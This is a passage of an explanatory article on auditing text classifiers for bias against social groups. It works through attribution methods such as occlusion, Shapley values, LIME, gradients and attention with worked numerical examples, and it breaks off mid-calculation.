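# Auditing text classifiers for bias through the words that drive their decisions

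## Text classifiers, bias and word attribution

A text classifier is a model that assigns a document to one of a fixed set of classes, usually with a probability. Examples include spam filters and the systems that websites use to find abusive comments. Word attribution methods give each word in a document an attribution score for how far it pushed the decision toward or away from a class. An auditor who suspects that a classifier treats some social group worse can use these scores to look for identity terms, which name a group ("Muslim", "woman", "gay"), or proxy words, which name no group but appear more often in texts by or about one. How much such a finding reveals about bias depends on how the classifier computes its probability and which kind of bias the auditor is looking for.

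### From words to numbers

Programmers can write classification rules by hand, such as one that labels a review positive if it contains "love" without "don't" in front. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call such rules fragile. The usual method is supervised learning, in which people label a training set of documents with the right classes and an algorithm searches for the numbers that best reproduce those labels.

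The simpler classifiers represent a document by its word counts and ignore word order. Common words such as "the" and "is" have high raw counts, so many systems use TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency), which multiplies each count by a factor that shrinks as the word appears in more documents across the collection. In the software library scikit-learn, the default factor is ln((1 + n)/(1 + d)) + 1, where n is the number of documents and d is the number that contain the word. In a four-sentence example from the documentation for scikit-learn's *TfidfTransformer*, "this" occurs in all four sentences and gets a factor of 1, "document" occurs in three and gets 1.22, and "second" occurs in one and gets 1.92. Identity terms are rare in most general collections, so TF-IDF tends to increase their weight relative to everyday words.

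Logistic regression, the standard simple classifier, has one weight for every word in its vocabulary. It multiplies each word's value by the word's weight, adds the products and a constant (the intercept), and converts the sum into a probability.

### A logistic regression by hand

Take a toy classifier for toxic comments that uses plain counts. Its intercept is −2.0. "Idiot" has a weight of +2.5, "gay" +1.4 and "thanks" −1.0, and every other word has a weight of zero. The comment is "Thanks for standing up for my gay friend when that idiot started on him." Each of the three words occurs once, so the sum is

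z = −2.0 + 2.5 + 1.4 − 1.0 = 0.9

The sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^−z), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Here it gives 0.71, which is above the usual threshold of 0.5, so the classifier labels the comment toxic.

The sum z is the natural logarithm of the odds of "toxic", which are the probability of "toxic" divided by the probability of "not toxic". For this comment, the odds are e^0.9, or about 2.5 to 1. One occurrence of "gay" adds 1.4 to z, which multiplies the odds by e^1.4, or about 4.1. Without that word, z is −0.5, the probability of "toxic" is 0.38, and the comment passes.

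The word "gay" multiplies the odds by four in every comment, but the change in probability depends on the other words. In a comment with none of the other listed words, "gay" raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.35. In one with a "thanks" and two "idiots", it raises the probability from 0.88 to 0.97. The online textbook chapter *Logistic Regression* notes that the odds interpretation holds when all other features remain the same. In real writing they seldom do, because a person who writes about a gay friend will also choose other words differently.

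A text classifier's inputs need not be words. Jurafsky and Martin's example scores a film review on six features, including the logarithm of the review's length. The weighted sum is 0.833, which gives a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive. Length contributes 2.93 to that sum, and without it the probability would be about 0.11. An auditor who looked only at the words would therefore miss the feature that made the prediction positive.

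Rare words need particular care. If a word occurs in only one class of the training set, training drives its weight very high, even if the pattern is accidental. Developers counter this with regularization, a penalty on large weights, but a handful of documents can still largely determine the weight of an uncommon identity term.

### Classifiers without one weight per word

Many current classifiers start from a transformer, a neural network that has already processed a very large amount of text. It reads tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each. *Masked Language Models*, a later chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, explains that this vector depends on the surrounding sentence. For example, the vectors for "die" form separate clusters for the verb and for the singular of "dice".

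Developers turn such a model into a classifier by fine-tuning it. They add a small final layer and train it on labelled documents, often adjusting the rest of the network slightly too. In BERT, a widely used transformer, the final layer takes the vector of a special marker at the front of the text, multiplies it by a set of weights and turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. Those weights apply to positions in the vector, so no single number in the model is the weight of "gay". The word can shift the probabilities one way in "my gay friend" and another way in an insult. A fine-tuned transformer can therefore draw distinctions that the toy classifier cannot, but auditors cannot look up a word's effect in a list of weights and need a separate method to calculate attribution scores.

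The other route is to prompt a large language model with the document and a description of the classes, and ask which class applies. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, set up both kinds of classifier for hate speech. They fine-tuned BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, and prompted three Llama and Qwen models with a definition of hate speech, the text and a question. They left out models that write out a chain of reasoning before answering, because attribution then mostly credited that reasoning rather than the words of the document. This limits the method, since scores for the model's own sentences give an auditor little information about the words of the person it judged.

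### Three meanings of bias

Every classifier needs some bias. A toxicity model, for example, is supposed to give toxic comments higher scores, as Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) observe in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. They call a bias unintended when the model performs better for comments containing some identity terms than for comments containing others. They distinguish bias from unfairness, which depends on how people use the scores. If a website deletes every comment above a threshold, a model that scores comments containing "gay" too high makes it harder to discuss gay life there. If moderators instead use the scores to decide which comments to review first before publication, comments containing the word may appear sooner than the rest, which disadvantages the other writers.

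Much of the research measures a group error gap, the difference between groups in the rate of false positives (harmless documents that the classifier flags) or of false negatives (toxic documents that it lets through). Dixon and colleagues calculate the false positive rate over a whole test set, calculate it again for the documents containing each identity term, and add up the absolute differences:

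gap = Σ |FPR − FPR_t|, summed over all terms t

They do the same for false negatives. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, point out that a model that gives every document the same label has a gap of zero but is useless. The gap is therefore informative only alongside a measure of accuracy.

Individual unfairness is the amount a classifier's output for a single text changes under a counterfactual swap, in which the auditor replaces one group's identity term with another's. *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods* (Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "women should rule the world" and "men should rule the world". In the toy classifier, changing "gay" to "straight" lowers the probability of "toxic" from 0.71 to 0.38, an individual unfairness of 0.33.

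With more than two groups, the measured unfairness depends on the formula. Wadhwa and colleagues take the absolute difference between the original output and each swapped version's output, then average the differences. Wang and colleagues average the outputs of the swapped versions first, then compare that average with the original. Suppose a sentence about Christians gets 0.5, the version about Muslims 0.7 and the version about Jews 0.3. The unfairness is 0.2 by the first formula and zero by the second, because the two differences cancel. Swaps can also produce nonsense, such as Zhang and colleagues' example "He gives birth", and a change in output on such a sentence is poor evidence of bias.

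A model can improve on one of these measures and get worse on the other. Wang and colleagues trained BERT on comments about black and white people, then trained it again with swapped copies of the training texts added. Average individual unfairness fell from 3.17 to 0.50, while the gap in false negative rates rose from 10.0 to 18.5 percentage points.

An unintended association occurs when a word counts toward a class although it should be irrelevant to it. The weight of +1.4 on "gay" in the toy classifier is an example. Such an association will often cause a group error gap, because it pushes harmless comments over the threshold, but a weight of 0.1 would seldom change a decision. A gap can also arise without an unintended association, for instance when a classifier fails to recognise insults aimed at one group. Attribution scores give direct evidence about unintended associations, but only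 indirect evidence about error gaps and individual unfairness.

### How skewed training data creates an association

Dixon and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and it gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. They traced the problem to word frequencies in the training data. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of comments were toxic, so by Bayes' rule, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). Zhang and colleagues counted directly in the released data and found 57.4%.

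Those counts are enough to calculate the weight a logistic regression would have if its only input were the presence of one identity term. Without regularization, that weight is the logarithm of an odds ratio, which is the odds of "toxic" among comments with the term divided by the odds among comments without it.

| Term | Comments containing it | Share toxic (Zhang and colleagues) | Resulting odds multiplier | Resulting weight |
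|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 868 | 57.4% | 13.1 | 2.6 |
| homosexual | 202 | 34.4% | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Mexican | 116 | 21.6% | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| blind | 257 | 14.8% | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| black | 1,123 | 13.1% | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| all comments | 159,686 | 9.6% | | |

This one-word classifier would call every comment containing "gay" toxic, since 57.4% is above the threshold. A classifier with a full vocabulary has better evidence. When a toxic comment contains both "gay" and an insult, training can put much of the weight on the insult. But some weight stays on "gay" if the data contain few harmless comments with the word, because a model that relies on it then makes few training mistakes to correct. Dixon and colleagues give this explanation for their neural network, which could in principle have used context.

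Researchers added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to a toxic-comment classifier's training data, choosing them to rebalance the identity terms. They also trained a control model with 4,620 random additions. They compared the models by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. On artificial sentences built around identity terms, AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960 with the balanced additions and fell to 0.946 with the random ones. AUC hardly changed on ordinary comments. The differences are small, but the control rules out the quantity of new text as the cause.

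A classifier can learn this bias even from correctly labelled data. Google's training material for developers, *Pinpointing the Bias*, describes a toxicity model whose makers had checked the labels for accuracy. A second audit found that most training comments with identity terms for race, religion and gender were labelled toxic, and that the labels were correct. Skew can also come from the make-up of the users, the prejudices of the people who label, and the way developers select comments for labelling, according to *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019). All of these sources can give a word the same weight, so an auditor cannot tell from an attribution score which one to fix.

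### Words that ought to matter

A large attribution score on an identity term can be appropriate, depending on the task. If a library sorts books by subject, "Muslim" should count toward "religion". "Pregnant" should count when an agency routes letters to its maternity benefits office, but presumably not when the same agency looks for fraud. Because the score is calculated the same way in both cases, someone has to decide separately what the task is and which words are proper evidence for it.

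Researchers also decide which words can fairly count as evidence, sometimes in a footnote to the method. Wang and colleagues excluded texts with slurs from their tests because a slur can reasonably be direct evidence of toxicity. Zhang and colleagues assume an ideal distribution of texts in which the group a sentence mentions has no bearing on whether it is toxic. They intend this distribution to represent a world without discrimination, and their original data do not fit it. When a toxicity classifier relies on words that name a group, its errors fall on people who use those words innocently, who are often members of the group. This makes it hard to defend the classifier on the ground that the correlation is real and ignoring it discards information.

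One remedy is to hide the identity terms. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced them with placeholders, which reduced individual unfairness to zero almost by definition. They advise against this because it discards useful information, although accuracy on their toxicity data fell only from 91.7% to 91.2%. A more serious objection is that proxy words stay in the text. Jurafsky and Martin cite findings that toxicity classifiers flag harmless sentences because they contain features of African-American English, which hiding identity terms would not remove.

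### One decision or the whole model

An explanation of one decision gives each word's contribution in one document, while a summary of the model describes how the model treats a word in general. The two are easy to relate in logistic regression, where a word's weight is the summary and the weight times the word's value in the document is the contribution. Even a word with a large weight therefore contributes nothing to a document that doesn't contain it.

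For a transformer, the auditor has to summarize each word's effect, usually by averaging its attribution scores over many documents, so the result depends on which documents are included. If "gay" pushes short comments toward "toxic" and long ones away from it, the average may be near zero even though the classifier keeps flagging short comments that contain the word. A single striking example can suggest a pattern that doesn't exist, since it may be the only one of its kind.

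### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two and that this is dangerous. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, it misleads the judge about the grounds of a decision with legal consequences, which may be worse than having no explanation.

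People cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need an explanation. Even if explanations help users make better decisions, they may not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. In a bias audit, a highlighted "gay" may therefore wrongly suggest that the model is prejudiced, and a highlighted "idiot" may wrongly suggest that it is not.

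The problem hardly arises for the toy classifier, because the model adds up exactly these products of weight and value. For a transformer, researchers use indirect tests, such as erasing the highest-scoring words to see whether the decision changes. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to pass such tests everywhere and propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which can differ between models, tasks and individual inputs. A recent thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks or models.

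## How a word's contribution is calculated

Every attribution score compares the classifier's output for a text with its output when a word is removed, weakened or replaced by something neutral. Methods differ in what they put in the word's place and in how they divide an effect that several words produce together. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both ranked the features identically. An auditor therefore has to know what each method does to the text before interpreting its scores.

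### Weights in linear models

An auditor with access to a logistic regression's weights can calculate each word's contribution without running the model, by multiplying the word's weight by its value.

A common refinement measures the word's value from its average. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced the widely used SHAP family of methods, give the score of a word in a linear model as

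score = weight × (value in this text − average value)

This holds if the words occur independently. Suppose "thanks" appears 0.1 times per comment on average. Its weight in the toy classifier is −1.0, so a comment with one "thanks" scores −0.9 for the word, and a comment without it scores +0.1, which means a missing word can count against a writer. The refinement makes little difference for rare words. If "gay" occurs 0.005 times per comment, its score falls from 1.4 to 1.393.

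### Occlusion

Occlusion deletes or masks one word, runs the classifier again and records the change:

score = f(text) − f(text without the word)

Occlusion scores a word by changing it and measuring how much the classifier's output probability drops. In an example from Mosca's (2020) thesis, *Explainability of Hate Speech Detection Models*, a classifier assigns a sentence a 0.9 probability of being hate speech. Changing one word lowers the probability to 0.8, and changing a different word instead lowers it to 0.5, so the two words score 0.1 and 0.4. Scoring every word in a text of n words takes n + 1 runs, one for the original text and one for each changed word. The auditor needs only the output probability, so occlusion also works on a vendor's classifier when outsiders can't inspect its internals.

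A word's score depends on whether the classifier's output is measured in log-odds or probability. In the toy classifier, "gay" always scores 1.4 in log-odds, but in probability it scores 0.33 in the comment about a friend and only 0.09 in the comment with one "thanks" and two "idiots". Probabilities show how close a word came to changing a decision, while log-odds are better for comparing a word's influence across texts.

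Deleting a word can also make the sentence ungrammatical. "He is a Muslim" becomes "He is a", and a transformer's output may change because of the broken grammar as well as the missing word. Many auditors therefore replace the word with a mask token, which models like BERT were trained on. Another option is to try many plausible replacements and average the outputs. If the replacements include "Christian" and "teacher", the score compares "Muslim" with other words that could describe the man, much like a counterfactual swap.

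### Two words that act together

Suppose a classifier gives the probability that a text is "suspect", and the text contains the words "Muslim" and "attack". The auditor runs the classifier on the text with both words, with each word alone, and with neither, leaving the rest of the text unchanged.

| Words present | Output |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.10 |
| "Muslim" only | 0.10 |
| "attack" only | 0.40 |
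| both | 0.80 |

Occlusion gives "Muslim" a score of 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 and "attack" a score of 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. These scores sum to 1.10, although the two words together raise the output by only 0.70. On its own, "attack" adds 0.30 and "Muslim" adds nothing. The other 0.40 appears only when both words are present. Deleting either word removes this joint effect, so occlusion counts it twice.

Occlusion can also miss an effect completely. If a text contains "Muslim" and "Islam", and either word is enough to raise the output from 0.10 to 0.80, deleting only one leaves the output at 0.80. Both words therefore score zero, even though together they raise the output by 0.70. An auditor can guard against this by also deleting all the identity terms at once.

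The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game, avoids both errors. It adds the words one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each word's effect:

| Order | Change from "Muslim" | Change from "attack" |
|---|---|---|
| "Muslim", then "attack" | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| "attack", then "Muslim" | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| average | 0.20 | 0.50 |

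These scores add up to 0.70. They have to, because every order starts at 0.10 and ends at 0.80, so the changes within each row already sum to 0.70. The averaging gives each word half of the joint effect. For a text of n words, the general formula is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over all sets of words that exclude word i, |S| is the number of words in the set, and v(S) is the output when only those words are present. The fraction is the share of orderings of the words in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

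Both pairs of scores are correct, but they measure different things. A man whose text the classifier flagged may ask whether this would have happened without the word "Muslim". Occlusion shows that it would not have, because the output would have been 0.40, below a threshold of 0.5. The Shapley value of 0.20 is the word's share of the total, and an auditor who took it for the effect of removing the word would underestimate that effect by half.

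Calculating exact Shapley values for a comment of n words takes 2^n runs of the classifier, which is 16,384 for the 14-word comment about the gay friend and over a million for a 20-word comment. Sampling word orders at random takes fewer runs, though halving the error requires four times as many samples. Grouping words into phrases also reduces the number of runs. Kaeberlein and Alikanhi (2025), in *Reversing Causal Assumptions*, did this for football fans' comments, using a classifier that predicted from each comment how likely the writer's team was to win. The phrase "bad game" scored −0.022, which partly explains why "game" alone had scored −0.006. For classifiers built from decision trees, the TreeSHAP algorithm uses the structure of the trees to calculate exact values quickly.

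The formula doesn't specify what it means for a word to be absent. The interventional version replaces the missing words regardless of which words remain. The conditional version averages the output over texts in which the remaining words occur. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when features are independent, which words rarely are. In the conditional version, "mosque" can receive a score because it tends to appear near "Muslim", even if the classifier ignores "mosque". The interventional version is therefore better for finding out which words the classifier uses, although it tests the classifier on some texts that nobody would write.

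### LIME and KernelSHAP

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a small linear model to the classifier's behaviour around a single text. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the steps:

1. Make thousands of copies of the text and delete a random set of words from each. If a word occurs several times, all its occurrences go together.
2. Run the classifier on every copy.
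3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original text and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance.
4. Select a small number of words, for example ten, and fit a weighted linear regression that predicts the output from which of them are present. The coefficients are the scores.

LIME needs only the classifier's outputs. In 2016, explaining one prediction from a model made of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 copies of the text with words deleted. Because the deletions are random, a second run gives slightly different scores.

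The weighting in step 3 can double the score of an identity term, yet many users leave it at its default. Suppose that, among the four versions of the text about the attack, the full text has a weight of 1, each version with one word missing has 0.5, and the version with neither word has 0.1. The regression then gives "Muslim" a score of 0.32 and "attack" 0.62. With equal weights, the scores are 0.20 and 0.50, the same as the Shapley values. As the weight of the version with neither word approaches zero, the scores approach 0.40 and 0.70, the same as those from occlusion.

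KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's paper, runs the same kind of regression with weights chosen to produce Shapley values. A copy with k of the n words left gets the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. In a ten-word text, a copy with one or nine words left weighs 70 times as much as a copy with five. The formula gives the full text and the empty one infinite weight, so the regression has to match the output for both exactly. In the example this fixes the total at 0.70. If "Muslim" scores a, "attack" must score 0.70 − a. The regression then misses the "Muslim only" output by a and the "attack only" output by 0.40 − a, and the sum of the squared errors is smallest at a = 0.20. With every possible copy, KernelSHAP returns the exact Shapley values. In practice it uses a sample, and the review *Algorithms to estimate Shapley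 value feature attributions* (2022) lists it among several such approximations.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a classifier they had trained to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME's explanation of one post gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. This suggested that the classifier relied on words unrelated to either subject, and word counts and new test data confirmed it. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On websites about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%.

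### Gradients

An auditor with access to the model's internals can compute gradients instead of deleting words. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradient for every token, however long the text is.

A token enters the network as an embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers, so its gradient is a list of the same length. There are two common ways to reduce the gradient to a single score. One is to take its length (the L2 norm). The other, input times gradient, multiplies each number in the embedding by the matching number in the gradient and adds up the products. For an embedding of (1, 2) and a gradient of (0.3, −0.4), the L2 norm is 0.5 and input times gradient is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. The minus sign shows that the token pushes the output down, which the L2 norm can't show because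 it is never negative.

A gradient measures the effect of a small change in the input, but adding or removing a word is a large change. Suppose a comment contains "idiot" three times and none of the toy classifier's other listed words. The insult raises the probability of "toxic" from 0.12 to 0.996. But the curve is nearly flat at 0.996, so input times gradient, applied to the word count, gives "idiot" a score of only 0.03. This problem, called saturation, affects clear-cut cases most, because the model's output there hardly responds to any small change.

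Integrated gradients solves this by averaging the gradient along a path from a neutral starting point, the baseline, to the actual text:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here x is the text, x′ is the baseline, and α moves from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the text. Software approximates the integral with a sum, typically over 20 to 300 steps, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass. The scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the text and the baseline, apart from a small error due to the steps. In the comment with three "idiots", the word gets the full 0.88.

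To apply gradients to the two-word example, let a and b be the amounts of "Muslim" and "attack", from 0 to 1. The simplest formula that matches all four outputs is

f = 0.10 + 0.30b + 0.40ab

When both words are fully present, the gradients are 0.40 for "Muslim" and 0.70 for "attack", the same as the occlusion scores. Their averages along the straight path from neither word to both are 0.20 and 0.50, the same as the Shapley values. Real networks may not behave this simply between the four combinations of present and absent words, so their gradient scores can differ from both the occlusion scores and the Shapley values.

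The scores depend on the baseline. If the path starts from a text that already contains "Muslim", only "attack" changes along the way, so "Muslim" scores 0 and "attack" scores 0.70. A baseline that keeps the identity term will always give that term a score of 0, whatever its actual influence. Many programs start from embeddings filled with zeros, which correspond to no word, and pass through intermediate points that correspond to no text. GradientSHAP instead averages over many baselines drawn from real data.

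Two related methods send a score backward through the network by fixed rules instead of calculating gradients. DeepLIFT compares each unit's value with its value for a baseline text and traces the differences back to the input. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output score among the units of each earlier layer in turn, keeping the total constant. Both methods need roughly one backward pass.

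### Attention weights

Transformers contain attention layers, in which each token's new vector is a weighted mix of information from the other tokens. The weights are positive and add up to 1. People often display them as an explanation because a single forward run produces them. However, a weight of 0.6 on "Muslim" from the marker that BERT uses for classification does not necessarily mean that the word accounts for 60% of the decision.

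An attention weight measures how much information flows from one position to another within one layer, but not what later layers do with it. It is never negative and doesn't depend on the class in question. By the later layers, the vector at the position of "Muslim" also contains information from its neighbours. Attention rollout accounts for this mixing by multiplying the we
ight matrices of all the layers together. It first averages each token's weights with a weight of 1 on the token itself and 0 on all others, because part of every vector passes through a layer unchanged. If the marker's weights are 0.6 on "Muslim" and 0.4 on itself, the averaged weights are 0.3 and 0.7.

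Attention rollout still doesn't measure how a word affects the output. Sarpong and Commey cite experiments in which very different attention weights led to nearly the same predictions. For a bias audit, a high attention weight is at most a reason to test the word with one of the other methods.

### Access and cost

| Method | Access needed | Runs for a text of n words | Score of "Muslim" | Score of "attack" |
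|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | outputs | n + 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| LIME | outputs | often thousands | 0.32* | 0.62* |
| Exact Shapley values | outputs | 2^n | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| KernelSHAP | outputs | as many as the auditor chooses | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Input times gradient | the model itself | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients | the model itself | 20–300 of each | 0.20 | 0.50 |
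| Attention | the model itself | 1 forward | none | none |

*With the weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 used above.

Wang and colleagues timed these methods on comments about black and white people, using a high-end graphics processor. For BERT, a gradient took 0.03 seconds per comment and occlusion took 0.33. For Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, a gradient took 0.24 seconds and occlusion took 4.2. At those speeds, scoring 100,000 documents with Qwen3-4B takes under seven hours with gradients and almost five days with occlusion. Integrated gradients took 1.8 seconds but needed 102 gigabytes of memory, exceeding the capacity of a single such processor. KernelSHAP took 1.4 seconds, less than occlusion, which suggests that it ran the model on fewer copies of each text than the text had words. With so few copies, its scores are rough estimates.

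### Signs and word fragments

A signed score shows whether a word pushed the output toward a class or away from it. An unsigned score, such as an attention weight or an L2 norm, shows only how much the word mattered. If "Muslim" gets an unsigned score of 0.3 in a fraud classifier, the word may have made a fraud prediction more likely or less likely. Either effect could be bias, but the two harm different people. A correct signed score gives more information, but the method has to get the direction right as well as the size. This is hard enough that unsigned versions sometimes do better, as later tests show.

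Tokenizers also split many words into fragments. "Rohingya" might become "Roh" and "ingya", with scores of 0.12 and 0.18. The word's score is then 0.30 if the auditor adds them, 0.15 if they average them, and 0.18 if they take the larger one. Adding is the natural choice for Shapley values and integrated gradients because it preserves their total. Averaging halves that total only because the word was split in two. Tokenizers split rare words more often than common ones, so averaging tends to understate the influence of less common group names. With occlusion, the auditor can avoid the problem by deleting all the fragments together.

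A similar choice arises when a text contains several identity terms. Wang and colleagues kept the score with the largest absolute value. If one term scores +0.30 and another −0.35, their rule gives −0.35, while the sum is only −0.05 because the two effects nearly cancel. They also tried sums and averages and found similar results overall.

### From single texts to a ranked word list

When an auditor averages a word's scores over many texts, positive and negative scores can cancel. Averaging the absolute values avoids this. If "Muslim" scores +0.4, −0.4 and +0.1 in three texts, the mean is only 0.03, while the mean absolute value is 0.30, which shows the word matters but not in which direction. Reporting both is safer, because a large gap between them means the word's effect depends on its context.

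Adding up a word's scores across texts favors common words. Ribeiro and colleagues rank words by the square root of the sum of their absolute LIME scores in SP-LIME, a procedure that picks a few representative texts to show the user. If "the" scores 0.01 in each of 1,000 texts, its scores add up to 10. If "asylum" scores 0.2 in each of ten texts, its scores add up to 2. So "the" ranks higher, although it has a twentieth of the influence in each text.

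Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023), in *Class Explanations*, developed a method that avoids this. They trained BERT to tell whether a speech in the Swedish parliament came from the Moderates or the Social Democrats, after removing most names of parties and people. The model was right on 78% of test speeches, compared with 77% for a logistic regression and 58% and 56% for two human readers. To find out which words it relied on, they took four steps:

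1. Run LIME on 2,000 further speeches and keep the ten highest-scoring words from each speech that the model classified correctly.
2. Sort the words by sign into one list per party.
3. Add up each word's scores, divide by the number of times the word occurs in the 2,000 speeches, and drop words that occur in only one or two speeches. Then rank the rest.
4. Print each top word with the 20 words before and after it, so that a person can judge how speakers used it.

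The division in step 3 ranks common words lower. Of the 1,456 words left for the Moderates, the highest-ranked were the Swedish terms for "left-wing government", "poverty alleviation" and "benefits dependency". The lowest were "som" ("as") and the articles "ett" and "en". When the team applied SP-LIME to the same model, the method's first example was a speech explained mainly by words such as "is", "the" and "we".

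They also tried a ranking that ignores the LIME scores after step 2. It uses principal component analysis to order words along the direction in which their embeddings vary most. In this data, that direction ran from political terms to everyday words. The model was right on 88% of the speeches whose ten words leaned toward the political end and 79% of the others, though only 211 speeches were in the first group. "Budget bill" appeared near the top of both parties' lists, probably because the two parties mention it in different contexts. Step 4 is needed because a list of single words cannot show this difference.

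An auditor looking for bias would have to change two parts of this method. First, it covers only correct decisions. False positives harm people, so the auditor should also run it on wrongly flagged texts, which Saynova and colleagues note is possible. Second, it treats common words as uninformative. They cite research linking how often people use such words to the writer's gender. A classifier could therefore pick up gender from small differences in the use of "also", and a list that ranks common words low would hide this.

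Frequency filters can also remove identity terms from the list. Kaeberlein and Alikanhi ranked words by median score, using minimums of 10 and 100 comments per word. The lower minimum let through specific words such as "announcers" and "garbage", while the higher one left mostly common words such as "worst", "losing" and "drive". A random tenth of the Wikipedia comments that Zhang and colleagues counted would include only about 12 with the word "Mexican", so a minimum of 100 would exclude it whatever its scores were. Auditors can avoid this by listing identity terms in advance and reporting their scores separately, with the number of texts each term appears in.

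### Classifiers made by prompting a language model

A prompted language model produces a probability for every possible next token rather than a class probability. If the prompt ends with a question and asks for only "Yes" or "No", as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the probability that the next token is "Yes" can serve as the output. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that choosing one token is a classification. All the methods above therefore still work for a one-token answer.

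The auditor should compare "Yes" with "No" instead of looking at "Yes" alone. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "No" 0.30, with the rest going to other openings such as "I" or "The". Deleting a word lowers "Yes" to 0.40 and "No" to 0.20. The model is now less likely to answer in the requested form, but "Yes" is still twice as likely as "No". Dividing the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No" gives 0.67 before and after the deletion, so the word's score is zero.

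The prompt also contains instructions and perhaps a definition of the class, and these affect the answer too. An auditor who wants to know how the model treats the document should delete words only from the document. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, recommends stating five things with any such score: the quantity it explains, what stays fixed, which output it concerns, how the model generates text, and which parts of the input can receive a score.

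*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) proposes another way to remove a token from a prompt. It keeps the token's position but treats its content as unknown, so any token in the vocabulary could be there. This avoids the broken sentences that deletion produces. The score reflects how much knowing the actual token changes the probability of the response.

The number of model calls is a bigger problem here than with BERT. LIME with 5,000 copies calls the model 5,000 times per document, or five million times for an audit of 1,000 documents. Scoring larger units takes fewer calls. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) argues for scoring whole sentences, partly because people find them easier to interpret. An auditor cannot tell from a sentence score whether "Muslim" or "attack" was responsible, but can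 use it to narrow the search. For a document with ten sentences of 20 words each, occluding every word takes 201 runs. Occluding each sentence and then each word of the most influential one takes 31. This shortcut will miss an identity term in a sentence that scores low overall.

Asking the model which words influenced it would take even less work. According to the same paper, however, this is circular because the explanation comes from the process the auditor wants to check, and the explanation can be plausible without being faithful.

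### Models that reason in text first

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so the label depends on both the document and the text the model has already written. Nguyen measured how the scores divide between the input and the generated text in a small language model that answered 120 general-knowledge questions in up to 16 tokens, without long reasoning. Integrated gradients assigned 29% of the total to tokens the model had just generated and 25% to the question.

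Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from such scores that the prompt had little influence. Suppose a fraud classifier reads a letter that mentions a mosque, writes "The applicant may have undeclared income from abroad", and then answers "suspect". The answer follows directly from the sentence the classifier wrote, so the words in that sentence get high scores and "mosque" gets a low one. But the classifier may have written the sentence only because of the word "mosque". If the auditor deletes that word from the letter but keeps the classifier's sentence, the answer will barely change, and the classifier will look unbiased.

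Walker and Ewetz try to trace the influence back to the document. Their method, CAGE, first uses any ordinary attribution method to score how much each generated token depends on every earlier one. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that each token's incoming influences add up to 1. Then it multiplies the influences along every path from the prompt to the answer. Say the answer "suspect" draws 0.1 of its influence directly from "mosque", 0.2 from the rest of the letter and 0.7 from the written reasoning. The reasoning in turn draws 0.8 from "mosque" and 0.2 from the rest. The total for "mosque" is

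0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.66

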